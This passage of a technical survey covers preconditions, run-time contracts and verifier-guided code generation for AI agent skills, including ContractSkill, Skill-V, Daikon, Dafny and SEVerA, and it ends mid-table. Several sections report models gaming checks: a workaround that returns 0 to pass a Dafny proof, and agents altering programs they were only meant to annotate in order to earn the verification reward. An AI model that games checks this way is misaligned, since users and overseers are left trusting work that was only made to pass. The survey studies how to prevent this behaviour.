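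Tests can accept more correct patches without accepting more wrong ones. In one version of their training, Mohsin and colleagues also penalised each assertion that rejected a correct patch. The tests then accepted more of the correct alternatives, up from 78% to 84%, and rejected slightly more of the wrong patches, up from 87.4% to 88%.

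## Writing preconditions down and checking them at run time

Even thorough tests check a function only before it enters the library, so another program can still call it with an empty log on the next public holiday. To catch this, the function can test its precondition every time it runs. The check applies to the input the function has received, so nobody has to predict that input. Somebody still has to work out which condition to test, though, and an agent that infers it from its own runs may miss a precondition that those runs always met.

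### From design by contract to agent skills

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, introduced design by contract in the 1980s. He compared a call between two pieces of code to a business deal. The caller must make the precondition true, and in return the called code must make the postcondition true. In Eiffel, programmers write both conditions next to the code, and the program can test them as it runs. If a condition is violated, the program stops there, before the violation can cause a confusing failure elsewhere.

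With a contract, the clinic's function might look like this:

```python
def average_wait(rows):
    """Mean wait in minutes. Needs at least one row."""
    if len(rows) == 0:
        raise NoPatients("the log has no rows")
    return sum(row.minutes for row in rows) / len(rows)
```

The function still stops on a holiday, but the error now includes the cause, and the description covers what callers should expect. The program that ranks clinics can catch this error and leave out the closed clinic.

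Some preconditions are easy to state but hard to test. The function receives only numbers, so it can't check whether they are in minutes or seconds. It could reject any average above 300, which would catch most logs in seconds but might also reject a valid log from a crisis at the clinic. A better solution is for `fetch_log` to record the unit with the data.

Contracts for agents often cover more than inputs and results. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a coding system in which each skill has a contract stating when it applies, what the agent must read first, which tools it may use, what it may change, what evidence proves success and when it must stop. Some of these rules came from failures. A server once accepted a deployment request before the new version was running, so the contract now requires evidence that the right version is running and healthy. The system enforces only some of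 its prohibitions in software and relies on the agent to obey the rest.

### How ContractSkill repairs a contract

In *ContractSkill* (March 2026), Lu, Zuo and colleagues applied contracts to skills for operating websites. They started from the SkillsBench finding that the skills agents write for themselves don't help on average. They argue that these skills fail partly because they leave their assumptions implicit, so a system can't check them or repair just the faulty part.

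In ContractSkill, a model first drafts a skill in ordinary language and then converts it into a structured record with six main fields:

- the goal
- the preconditions
- an ordered list of steps
- the postconditions
- recovery rules for when something goes wrong
- termination checks, which determine when to stop

Each step contains a selector that identifies a page element, an action such as clicking or typing, any arguments, and an assertion about what the page should show afterwards. After typing, for example, the assertion might require the field to contain the typed text. The system finds each element again after every action, using its role, visible text and stable attributes.

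A program then runs the skill and checks page addresses, text and form values. If the skill fails, the program reports the failed step, part of the record of the run and one of five error codes:

| Error code | Meaning | Usual patch |
|---|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND | No valid element matches the selector | Replace or widen the selector |
| WRONG_STATE | The page violates a precondition of the step | Add the missing precondition |
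| ASSERT_FAIL | The action finished without the expected result | Add a postcondition that shows completion |
| INPUT_INVALID | The page does not allow the arguments | Correct the arguments |
| LOOP_TIMEOUT | The agent repeats useless actions or runs out of steps | None specified |

A fifth patch adds a recovery action, such as closing a pop-up or reloading the page. The model usually makes one to three patches per round. The system runs the patched skill again and accepts it only if this score increases:

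J(s) = Succ(s) − λ · Cost(s) − γ · Edit(s, s₀)

Succ is the success rate, Cost measures actions or tool calls, and Edit measures how much the skill s differs from the original draft s₀. The constants λ and γ set the weights of the two penalties.

Suppose a skill's score is its success rate minus 0.01 for each action it takes on average and 0.02 for each edit made to it. A draft succeeds in 6 of 10 runs with an average of four actions, so it scores 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. A patch that closes a pop-up raises success to 8 of 10 and the average to five actions. The score rises to 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.73, and the system accepts the patch. In the other two runs the product is out of stock, so a second patch adds a precondition that makes the skill stop early. Success stays at 8 of 10, the average falls to 4.6 actions, and the score drops to 0.80 − 0.046 − 0.04 = 0.714. The system rejects this patch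 even though stopping was right, because a correct refusal improves the score only through the actions it saves.

### Results on VisualWebArena and MiniWoB

Lu and colleagues tested ContractSkill on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which simulates realistic websites with images, and on ten instances each of 20 simple browser tasks from MiniWoB. They report three runs of each benchmark, which makes 300 evaluations per setting on VisualWebArena and 600 on MiniWoB.

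| Benchmark and model | No skill | Skill without repair | ContractSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GLM-4.6V | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.6V | 61.5% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| MiniWoB, Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.5% | 60.5% | 81.0% |

ContractSkill did best in all four comparisons. On VisualWebArena, agents did worse with unrepaired skills than with no skill. They took only about two actions per task with these skills, compared with nine to thirteen without, because they followed a wrong procedure and stopped before they could recover. Lu and colleagues often found wrong selectors, missing preconditions and stopping rules that applied too early in these failures.

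The VisualWebArena figures don't match the stated sample size. No whole number of successes out of 300 gives exactly 12.5% or 37.5%, but all six percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 64. If 64 is the true sample size, Qwen's gain over no skill is 24 successes against 18, which could easily be chance. GLM's gain, 18 against 8, is more convincing.

The repaired skills also had an advantage that the two alternatives lacked, since the system could try again after a verifier's verdict. The MiniWoB experiments partly separate this advantage from the effect of the contract:

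| Method on MiniWoB | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full ContractSkill | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| Repairs may change any part of the skill | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| No identification of the failed part | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Free rewriting as text after a failure | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| No repair | 66.5% | 60.5% |

Rewriting the skill as ordinary text did not help, so a second chance alone can't explain the gains. Knowing where the skill failed and limiting the edit both helped. However, no variant removed only the preconditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the run-time checks contributed. The gains came mostly from a few tasks, including two login tasks and a menu task. On a task with collapsible page sections, the agent did best without a skill.

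In one VisualWebArena example, a skill found a post about the moon but stopped before completing the task, and the repair added a click and an answer. None of the five patches, as described, adds ordinary steps like these, so the list must leave out some kinds of edits.

Lu and colleagues then had each model use skills that the other had repaired. On VisualWebArena, the models succeeded in 80.4% of tasks with these transferred skills, compared with 32.6% with skills they had written themselves. On MiniWoB, they succeeded in 96.2% with transferred skills and 83.5% with their own. But the test included only tasks that at least one model had originally solved, including some that only one had solved, which favours transferred skills. The VisualWebArena percentages are also consistent with a sample of just 46 tasks, 24 for one direction of transfer and 22 for the other. Lu and colleagues claim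 only that repaired skills can work with another model on the same benchmark, not that they work on new tasks. They also warn that fixed checks have difficulty verifying pages that are visually ambiguous or change quickly.

### Typed contracts and activation predicates

Of the 35 representative methods in Li's survey of skill libraries, only two, ContractSkill and *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), use what the survey calls a contract. A SkillOps contract contains a precondition, an operation, the result it produces, a validator for that result, and known failure modes. The planner leaves out skills whose preconditions don't hold. It connects two skills directly only if the first produces the type of data the second needs. Otherwise, it can insert an adapter to convert the data.

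An adapter of this kind could convert a clinic's log from seconds to minutes if the type includes the unit. A type check would still pass an empty log, because it has the same type as a full one. The chain from `fetch_log` to `average_wait` also needs to check the value itself, to confirm that the log contains entries.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, SkillOps with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 79.5% of tasks, against 70.6% for the best alternative. Without the internal contracts, its success rate fell to 72.2%. This is weak evidence about run-time checks, because a task counted as a success if the plan exactly matched the reference plan, and all the agents received the correct arguments in advance. When Song and colleagues used SkillOps only to clean up the library for seven other agents, those agents' success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points.

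An activation predicate is a test that determines when a skill should act. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) store each skill as a program with two functions. The predicate, `should_activate`, examines the agent's situation and its next proposed action. If it returns true, `intervene` replaces the action or adds advice. For example, when an agent is about to give a final answer without having read any source, a skill can make it read one first.

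A skill's activation predicate can be true when its precondition is false. For example, a skill that replaces an early answer with another search activates correctly when evidence is missing, but the search will fail if the search tool is offline.

These programs came from failures in the training data. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an agent using them answered 51.0% of web-search questions correctly, compared with 31.2% for a similar agent without them and 20.5% when the model was given skills as text. In a version that also trained the model, accuracy was 59.3% with a fixed library and 60.3% when the system could add new programs that passed both execution tests and a review by another model. Without these two filters, accuracy fell to 36.3%.

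*Skill-V* checks contracts before a task starts, when it chooses skills from the library. A trained Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded on 71.9% of ALFWorld tasks when skills were chosen by similarity of meaning alone. Adding fixed contract checks raised this to 89.1%, and using a second model to judge whether each skill applied raised it to 95.3%. The second model confidently rejected 29.6% of the candidates.

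### Inferring preconditions from runs

All these checks depend on someone having found the right condition. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) points out that systems such as SkillOps assume the contract already exists, and it extracts one from a skill's written instructions. This method can't recover a condition the instructions omit. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) has a model write preconditions and postconditions from recorded runs and prompts it to assume no prerequisite from the caller. This encourages skills that do their own setup but doesn't identify which setup they need. In Liu and colleagues' system, the reviewing model rated the new programs on five criteria. The lowest average rating was 0.75 out of 1, for when the programs activate, compared with 0.95 for whether they run.

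Software engineers inferred conditions from program runs long before language models existed. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records a program's values as it enters and leaves each procedure. Daikon tests these values against 75 kinds of property, such as "never zero" or "sorted", and reports the properties that held in every run. Those found at entry are likely preconditions, and those found at exit are likely postconditions.

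In one example, Daikon reported that a stack never contained a null reference. The program allowed null references, but the tests had never added one. Ernst and colleagues still consider the report useful because it exposes a gap in the tests.

Daikon also estimates how likely each property is to appear by chance and drops those that could be coincidences. This helps with small samples but not with biased ones. If half of all pages were in English, the probability of seeing ten English pages in a row would be about 0.1%, so the pattern would look statistically sound. It would still be accidental if the agent's browser was set to English. Inference can work well when the tests are varied. In one set of Java programs, a separate checker proved over 95% of the properties Daikon reported.

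Some other methods also learn from failures, by collecting inputs that work and inputs that cause crashes, then looking for a condition that separates them. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) describes a method that starts from the code and repeatedly uses a test generator to find inputs that still crash it, changing the condition each time to exclude them.

Such a method should quickly find that the clinic's original function needs a log with at least one row. It would miss the required unit, because a log in seconds causes no crash. It would also find nothing in the version that returns 0 for an empty log, because that workaround removed the crash that would have revealed the precondition.

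### Keeping every fact that was always true

A more cautious method comes from automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider a planner that has only records of successful runs and must never attempt an action that fails. For each action, they start by treating every fact about the world as a precondition. They then delete each fact that was false before some successful use of the action. In symbols, the true precondition pre(a) of an action a lies between two limits:

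∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ the facts true in every recorded state before a

The lower limit is the empty set, because all the shared facts may be accidental. The planner uses the upper limit. After one recorded delivery, for example, it may let a truck drive from A to B only if a package is where it was on that trip. A second recorded delivery with the package elsewhere removes this condition.

Any plan that satisfies the learned preconditions will work, but the planner may fail to find a plan for a solvable problem. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, show that the preconditions are as loose as the records safely allow, since any looser ones could be wrong. These guarantees require the recorded states to include every relevant fact and each action to have a predictable effect. A web agent usually can't see a shop's stock or whether another customer is about to buy the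 last item.

### A checkout that needs English pages

Suppose an agent has recorded ten successful checkouts in an online shop. Each began with the user logged in, at least one item in the cart and the page in English. The skill finds its buttons by their role on the page, so it works in any language, but it does need a logged-in user and an item. The table compares a skill without a precondition with one that requires all three facts:

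| Situation | No precondition | All three facts required |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in, item in cart, English page | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Logged in, item in cart, French page | Succeeds | Refuses needlessly |
| Logged in, empty cart, English page | Runs and fails | Refuses correctly |

A precondition is too strong if it excludes situations where the code would work, and too weak if it allows situations where the code fails. The learned condition is too strong because it requires English, while having no condition at all is too weak. A condition can also be both. If the agent had never recorded the contents of the cart, it would have learned "logged in and English", which rejects French pages and accepts empty carts.

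Whether a condition is too strong depends on the code as well as the task. If the skill looked for a button labelled "Check out", it would need an English page even though the task does not. Changing how the skill finds the button would then be a better repair.

The ten successes leave eight possible preconditions, since each of the three facts may or may not matter. Other runs can narrow these down:

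| Additional run | Possible preconditions left |
|---|---|
| Success on a French page | 4 |
| Failure with an empty cart, all else as usual | 2 |
| Failure while logged out, all else as usual | 1 |

Two of the three informative runs are failures, and many web-agent systems discard failed runs. Successful runs alone can show that a fact is unnecessary, but not that it is necessary. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes a way to represent all the models that fit the evidence. The strictest models allow only actions that will succeed, while the most permissive allow every workable plan. Failed runs help make the permissive models more accurate.

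### The coverage problem returns

An accidental condition is dropped from the learned precondition only when a run succeeds without it, so the agent again depends on seeing rare cases. If 2% of checkouts happen on French pages, there is about a 13% chance that 100 independent runs will include none. With twenty accidental conditions, each false in 2% of runs, the learned precondition would still contain between two and three of them on average after those 100 runs.

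As long as the shop's customers stay the same, this does limited harm. Two or three unnecessary conditions, each false 2% of the time, would make the skill refuse about 5% of valid checkouts. Stern and Juba's main theorem relies on the same idea, that conditions which are rarely false rarely prevent a plan. It gives a sufficient number of recorded runs:

m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

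Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of facts, and d is the largest number of values any fact can take. With probability 1 − δ, the planner can then solve all but a fraction ε of new problems. For 10 actions, 20 true-or-false facts, and ε and δ both 0.05, about 7,900 runs are enough.

Often far fewer runs are enough. Juba and colleagues learned the exact rules of twelve benchmark domains from at most two runs each, because their method learns one rule for all trucks and places instead of a separate rule for each combination. Other environments are much harder. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) studies actions whose effects depend on the situation and constructs a case where any safe method would have to observe at least three quarters of the possible goals.

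The theorem also assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the shop opens in France, the skill will refuse every customer there. Those refusals prevent the successful run that would show English isn't needed. A skill whose precondition is too weak at least produces failures that someone may notice.

An agent can treat an unfamiliar situation differently from one known to fail. *Precondition Inference via Partitioning of Initial States* (Kafle, Gange and colleagues, 2018) divides a program's starting states into safe, unsafe and unknown, then concentrates the analysis on the unknown ones. The method analyses code, but an agent could sort situations in a similar way. The French page would be unknown, so the agent could try the checkout in a sandbox or ask the user before buying anything.

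Skill-V strengthens or weakens its contracts during training. A contract may be too weak if a run satisfies it but fails the task, or too strong if a run violates it but succeeds. A revision must not increase the number of disagreements between contract and outcome on stored runs, reject a larger share of the successful ones, or lower a combined measure of accuracy.

The full system succeeded in 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks. When it added skills and revised contracts only after failures, it succeeded in 67.2%, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed. Without the test on stored runs, the system made 46 revisions instead of 10 and succeeded in 75.0% of tasks. The agent's model trained along with the library, and *Skill-V* gives no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may come from training. Testing on stored runs also can't catch mistakes about situations those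 runs don't include.

### The cost of checks and fallbacks

Run-time checks needn't add much computation. Testing whether a list is empty takes almost no time, and checks on an agent's behaviour can save work by preventing useless actions. In Liu and colleagues' web-search experiment, the programs reduced average token use per question from 23,600 to 20,000 and average time from 11.8 to 10.0 seconds. Repair, however, can increase token use. With Qwen on MiniWoB, ContractSkill used 7,900 tokens per task, compared with 4,500 for skills without repair.

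The result of a check can also be out of date by the time the code acts. The user might empty the cart in another browser tab just after the skill has checked it. Checking again before payment shortens this gap, but only the shop's system can close it, by checking the cart and placing the order as a single operation.

When a check fails, the skill can stop or try to recover. A good recovery makes the precondition true and then tests it again. For example, if the user is logged out, the skill can ask them to log in, then repeat the check before continuing. If the cart is empty, a model might write a bad fallback that adds the shop's most popular product. The precondition would then hold and the checkout would succeed, but the user would receive something they never asked for. A postcondition that checks only whether an order exists would miss this, so it must also check that the order contains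 the right items.

Fallbacks are small edits, so a rule that penalises large changes tends to favour them. Small edits did better than broad ones in ContractSkill's experiments, but the MiniWoB skills there averaged only about two actions, which left little to reorganise. In a longer skill, each fallback adds another path through the code. Five independent fallbacks can activate in 32 combinations, most of them too rare for ordinary runs to test.

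Liu and colleagues found a small example of this. In 8.7% of the failures their system recovered from, an earlier program had wrongly overridden the agent's decision. The system responded with another program that falls back to a new search, and average accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

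## Generating code under a verifier that covers all inputs

A run-time check acts only after a bad input arrives. A verifier that reasons about every possible input could find the empty-log case before the clinic's function enters the library, and the model could use the reported violation to correct the function. In verifier-guided generation, a model proposes code, a verifier searches for violations of the specification, and the model revises the code until the verifier finds none. ContractSkill used a similar loop, but its verifier checked only the pages that came up in a run.

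### Counterexamples instead of failed runs

Such loops are older than language models. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the subject of Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 thesis, looks for a program f such that

for every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

where Φ is the precondition, Ψ is the postcondition and the arrow means "implies". A synthesiser first finds a program that meets this specification on a small set of inputs. A verifier then searches all other inputs for one where the program fails. That input is a counterexample, and it joins the set for the next round.

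Suppose the clinic's specification requires the code to return the mean wait if the log has rows and "no data" if it has none. The set starts with a single log, which contains one wait of 10 minutes.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return the first wait | Waits of 10 and 20, whose mean is 15 |
| 2 | Add the waits and divide by the number of rows | The empty log |
| 3 | The same, but return "no data" for an empty log | None exists |

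The third candidate can't return 0 for an empty log, because the empty log is now in the set and the specification doesn't allow 0 for it. This loop stops when no failing input exists, whereas an ordinary repair loop stops when the known cases pass. It therefore needs a complete specification and a verifier that can search every input.

### A network model that learns from router software

Network verification is a case where the specification is missing. Routers exchange messages to decide where to send data, and a network verifier uses a logical model of this process to check, for instance, that two machines stay connected whichever link fails. Experts write these models by hand, but router software often departs from the published standards and changes between versions. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had a coding agent extend such a model,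 using the router software's behaviour as the specification.

Each test scenario combines a network configuration with one concrete environment, such as a particular failed link. A trusted reference, either a simulator or emulated routers, computes the routes for that scenario. A solver then answers two questions about the model. Writing e for the environment, r for a route from the reference and r# for the model's version of it, the questions concern these two formulas:

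e ∧ (r = r# for every route) should have a solution

e ∧ (r ≠ r# for some route) should have none

The first formula fails if the model rules out the real routes, and the second fails if the model also allows other routes. Either failure gives the coding agent a counterexample. After each edit, the system reruns all scenarios, and a second agent reads the new code and invents scenarios that the code might handle incorrectly.

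Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each added three routing features to a verifier of about 3,000 lines, for $19 to $42 per feature. The final results of all six runs fully agreed with the reference on 544 to 648 scenarios. The smaller Haiku 4.5 failed on all three features. In one case, the agents first applied two tie-breaking rules in the order given in the published standard. Counterexamples led them to reverse the order to match the software.

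Protogeros and colleagues point out that full agreement certifies the model only on the scenarios in the collection. In at least five of the six runs, the second agent's new scenarios exposed errors in a model that had passed all the earlier ones. The loop stopped when that agent ran out of ideas, so counterexamples may have remained.

The finished verifier can still prove a statement about every possible link failure, but the proof is about the model, which the researchers compared with the reference at only a few hundred points. The proof therefore has its own precondition, that the network also follows the model in scenarios nobody tried. Models written by experts have the same weakness. Protogeros and colleagues suggest reducing it by applying mutation testing to the model instead of a program.

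### The weakest precondition of the waiting-time function

For a small program with a written specification, a verifier can reason from the code itself. The weakest precondition of code C for a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition that guarantees that C finishes without crashing and that Q then holds. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in the 1970s. The calculation starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code. For an assignment, which stores the value of an expression E in a variable v, the rule is

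wp(v := E, Q) = E has a value, and Q holds with E in place of v

The waiting-time function consists of three assignments:

```
total  := sum of the waits
n      := number of rows
result := total / n
```

The postcondition Q is that the result equals the sum of the waits divided by the number of rows. The calculation has three steps:

1. Before the last assignment, n must not be 0, and total / n must equal the sum divided by the number of rows.
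2. Before the second assignment, the number of rows takes the place of n. It must not be 0, and total divided by it must equal the sum divided by it.
3. Before the first assignment, the sum takes the place of total. The equation now has the same expression on both sides, so it is always true.

Only the condition on the number of rows remains. Since that number is never negative,

wp(average_wait, Q) = the number of rows is above zero

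This is the hidden precondition, and the calculation finds it without any runs. The weakest precondition is exactly as strong as needed, but only for the chosen Q. Here it doesn't require the values to be in minutes because Q doesn't refer to minutes. If each log recorded its unit and Q required a mean in minutes, the same calculation would add a condition on the unit.

Loops are harder to verify because the number of steps varies with the input. A proof then needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. For a loop that adds up the waits, the invariant could be that the total so far equals the sum of the rows read so far. Language models have become good at finding these invariants. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model repeatedly rewrites code, invariants and arguments for termination until a verifier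 accepts them. It succeeded on 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%.

### A proof that allows "return 0"

Dafny, the language of those programs, has a built-in verifier. Programmers write preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The clinic's function could look like this, with `Sum` defined elsewhere and `|waits|` standing for the number of waits:

```dafny
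method AverageWait(waits: seq<real>) returns (result: real)
  ensures |waits| > 0 ==> result == Sum(waits) / (|waits| as real)
{
  result := Sum(waits) / (|waits| as real);
}
```

Dafny rejects this code because it could divide by zero. If the programmer adds the line `requires |waits| > 0`, Dafny accepts it and also checks that every call from other verified code meets this condition. A verified program that chained `fetch_log` and this function would fail the check unless Dafny could prove that the log has at least one row.

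But a model that receives the division error might instead insert this line at the top of the function:

```dafny
  if |waits| == 0 { return 0.0; }
```

Dafny also accepts this version, without any precondition. The postcondition applies only if there is at least one wait, so it holds for an empty log whatever the function returns. The workaround now has a machine-checked proof that covers every input, but Dafny would also accept a version that returns 999 for an empty log.

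A verifier can reject the 0 only if the specification defines a different result for an empty log, such as an explicit "no data" value. A proof removes the need to test every case, but somebody still has to think of the cases. This may be easier with a specification than with a test suite, because a reader who sees the condition `|waits| > 0` can ask what should happen when `waits` is empty.

### SEVerA

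Many agent programs call a language model while they run, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will return. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, present a system that writes such programs and proves that they satisfy a specification anyway. A planner model writes each program f in Dafny. The system has a set D of training examples and a reward R for each output, and it tries to solve this problem:

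maximise over f: the average of R(x, f(x)) over the inputs x in D

subject to: for every x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

In one task, the agent receives a Dafny program and must add annotations, such as loop invariants, so that the program verifies. The reward is 1 if it verifies and 0 otherwise. The precondition is that the input parses as a Dafny program. The postcondition is that the output also parses and differs from the input only in its annotations. Without this limit on edits, an agent could earn the reward by replacing the program with one that is easier to verify.

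Every call to a model goes through a wrapper with its own contract:

1. A small program builds the prompt from the inputs.
2. The model produces an output.
3. A checker compares the output with the contract and returns it if it passes.
4. If it fails, the violated conditions go into the next prompt, and the model tries again, up to five times in all.
5. If every attempt fails, a fallback program that uses no model supplies the output.

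Dafny proves beforehand that the fallback satisfies the contract. Since every output has either passed the checker or come from the fallback, the contract holds whatever the model does, even after further training. In the annotation task, the fallback returns the input program unchanged, so the output is readable and contains no forbidden edits.

Banerjee and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In the ideation stage, the planner defines the wrapped model calls with their contracts, prompts and fallbacks. In the search stage, it writes a program that uses these calls and some library functions. In the verification stage, Dafny tries to prove that the program satisfies the specification, using only the calls' contracts, and returns any path it could not prove. In the learning stage, the system trains the models inside the wrappers to increase the reward and satisfy their contracts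 more often. The planner then receives the inputs with low rewards and writes another program. After at most ten rounds, the system returns the verified program with the highest reward.

A task about recovering a formula from noisy data shows why the proof doesn't have to be repeated after training. The true formula was √(1.23x) for positive x, and the specification gave two known lower limits on the result, x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and √x for x above 1. The planner first proposed a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because the result is 0 if a and b are both 0. The next program returned a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, which satisfies both limits for all allowed values of a and d. Training could therefore adjust a and d within those ranges without a new proof, and it produced 1.11 and 0.503, very close to the true formula.

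### The soundness claim and its assumptions

The main theorem states that any program SEVerA returns satisfies the specification for every valid input and for any parameter values of the models inside the program. SEVerA may return no program, as it did for 2 of 35 formula tasks.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that the system doesn't prove. Dafny doesn't analyze the library functions' code and relies instead on axioms that describe them. Banerjee and colleagues assume that these axioms are true and that every library function finishes and has no side effects. They also assume that Dafny's translator preserves the program's meaning when it converts the verified code to Python.

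An axiom can have a hidden precondition too. Under one axiom in the paper, raising any x of at most 1 to a larger power never gives a larger result. This is true for x between 0 and 1 but not for x = −2, since (−2)² is 4 and (−2)¹ is −2. The formula program uses the axiom only for positive x, and the power function's contract may exclude negative numbers. If it doesn't, a verifier could use this axiom to accept a program that is wrong for negative inputs.

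SEVerA also assumes that its checkers are correct. In the annotation task, earlier tools compared programs as text and missed some of the changes that agents made. SEVerA compares the structure of the programs instead. If that comparison missed a change, the wrapper would pass the altered program on as compliant. Banerjee and colleagues report no violations on any test set, but they define a violation by the same checkers that filter the outputs, so this result is only weak evidence that the checkers are correct.

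### What the constraints were worth

The table shows the share of test tasks that each method solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds the annotations in HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, does the tasks in the other three benchmarks. In τ²-bench, it acts as an agent that handles customers' requests by calling tools under a company's rules, and in GSM-Symbolic, it turns school maths problems into symbolic expressions.

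| Benchmark | Best other method with the same model | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA | Fallback supplied the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | not reported | 66.0% | 2.1% |

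Without constraints, the agents changed the program they were supposed to annotate in 5.1% of HumanEvalDafny tasks and had a violation rate of 25.5% on the airline tasks. Only GSM-Symbolic, one of the five benchmarks, included the learning stage, which raised the result from 53.2% to 66.0%. The other benchmarks omitted it because Claude's parameters were not accessible and training on the long customer conversations would have been too expensive.

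Some of the test sets were very small. The airline percentages correspond to 20 successes in 38 tasks for the full system, 17 without constraints and 15 for the other method, so those differences could easily be due to chance. On GSM-Symbolic, the percentages fit 31 successes against 21 in 47 tasks. The HumanEvalDafny result, apparently 96 successes against 86 in 99 tasks, is more convincing.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that the constraints improve performance because they rule out shortcuts and push the planner towards better programs. The comparison in the table only partly supports this. On the customer-service tasks, the planner without constraints did not see the company's rules, so the full system had more information as well as a stricter check. There is better evidence that telling the planner which conditions it violated helps. When the wrapper left the violated conditions out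 of the next prompt, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, and the fallback supplied 9.1% of the outputs instead of 5.1%.

### Safe programs that do little

A program can satisfy its specification and still be useless. The fallbacks alone solved at most 5.4% of the tasks on four of the benchmarks, but 29.3% on DafnyBench, where some programs verify without added annotations. A fallback that silently returns a permissible result has the same drawback as the clinic's 0, because the caller can't tell it from a real answer. Banerjee and colleagues mention that the wrapper could instead raise an error and leave the surrounding program to handle it.

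The specifications were weak. On GSM-Symbolic, the specification required only that an expression have valid syntax. The final agent never violated it but still got 34% of the answers wrong. On the airline tasks, every tool call followed the rules, but 47% of the requests failed.

A proof can also be empty because its precondition is too strong. The triple {false} C {Q} holds for any code C, since no input satisfies the precondition. If the clinic's function required a log with more than 0 rows and fewer than 1, Dafny would accept any function body that terminates. Requiring at least 1,000 rows would be less obviously wrong but would still make the function useless to a small clinic.

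Verifying the calling code would expose such a condition, because the verifier could not prove that the call meets it. Unverified code gets no such check, and Dafny removes `requires` lines when it translates a program to Python, so an unverified program in the agent's library could still call the proved function with an empty log and crash. A verified function therefore needs a run-time check wherever unverified code can call it.

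### Accepted proofs without a postcondition

Verifiers accept a lot of code with hardly any specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a model writes Dafny code and a translator converts it to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had shown that the code finishes and doesn't crash if the examples in it were right, but not that it solves the problem.

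Most of them solved it, since 92.6% of all solutions passed the benchmark's tests, but the proof added little evidence that the code was good. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the missing postconditions at least partly to the example in the original prompt, which had none.

They propose a quick check that requires at least one postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval solutions passed it, but this figure overstates the problem because the check also rejects meaningful postconditions written directly in the code. The check was useful in their own system, where a model had produced code with the postcondition `result >= 0`. A program that returned 0 would satisfy this, although the task required something quite different.

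Their system now rejects every component that fails the check, but this doesn't ensure that the specification is right. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests (124 of 1,080 and 229 of 1,545). Faults in the translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. A further check on the second set ran the specifications on correct and incorrect answers. Of the 1,316 Dafny-verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that passed this check.

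### How often models write the right specification

Benchmarks of verified code differ in how much they give the model. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for code with a proof. Models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. Adding a description of each task in ordinary language did not help significantly. Because the specifications were supplied, these rates don't measure whether the models could have written them.

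*VERINA* (2025) separates code, specifications and proofs into three tasks, and *VeriContest* (2026) measures all three on 1,006 competition problems in Rust. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2%, proofs for 13.8%, and all three for 6.8%. The figure for proofs may already be out of date, since a later paper is titled *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). Faster progress on proofs would make the quality of specifications matter more, because a verifier would then accept more programs that satisfy a wrong specification.

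When a system fails to produce all three, it is often unclear whether the specification, the code or the proof was at fault, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, therefore tested specifications alone. Their simplest example is a program that receives a sorted list and returns the first position of a given number, or −1 if the number is absent. A specification for it can go wrong in four ways:

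| Faulty specification | Type of mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | Precondition too strong | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
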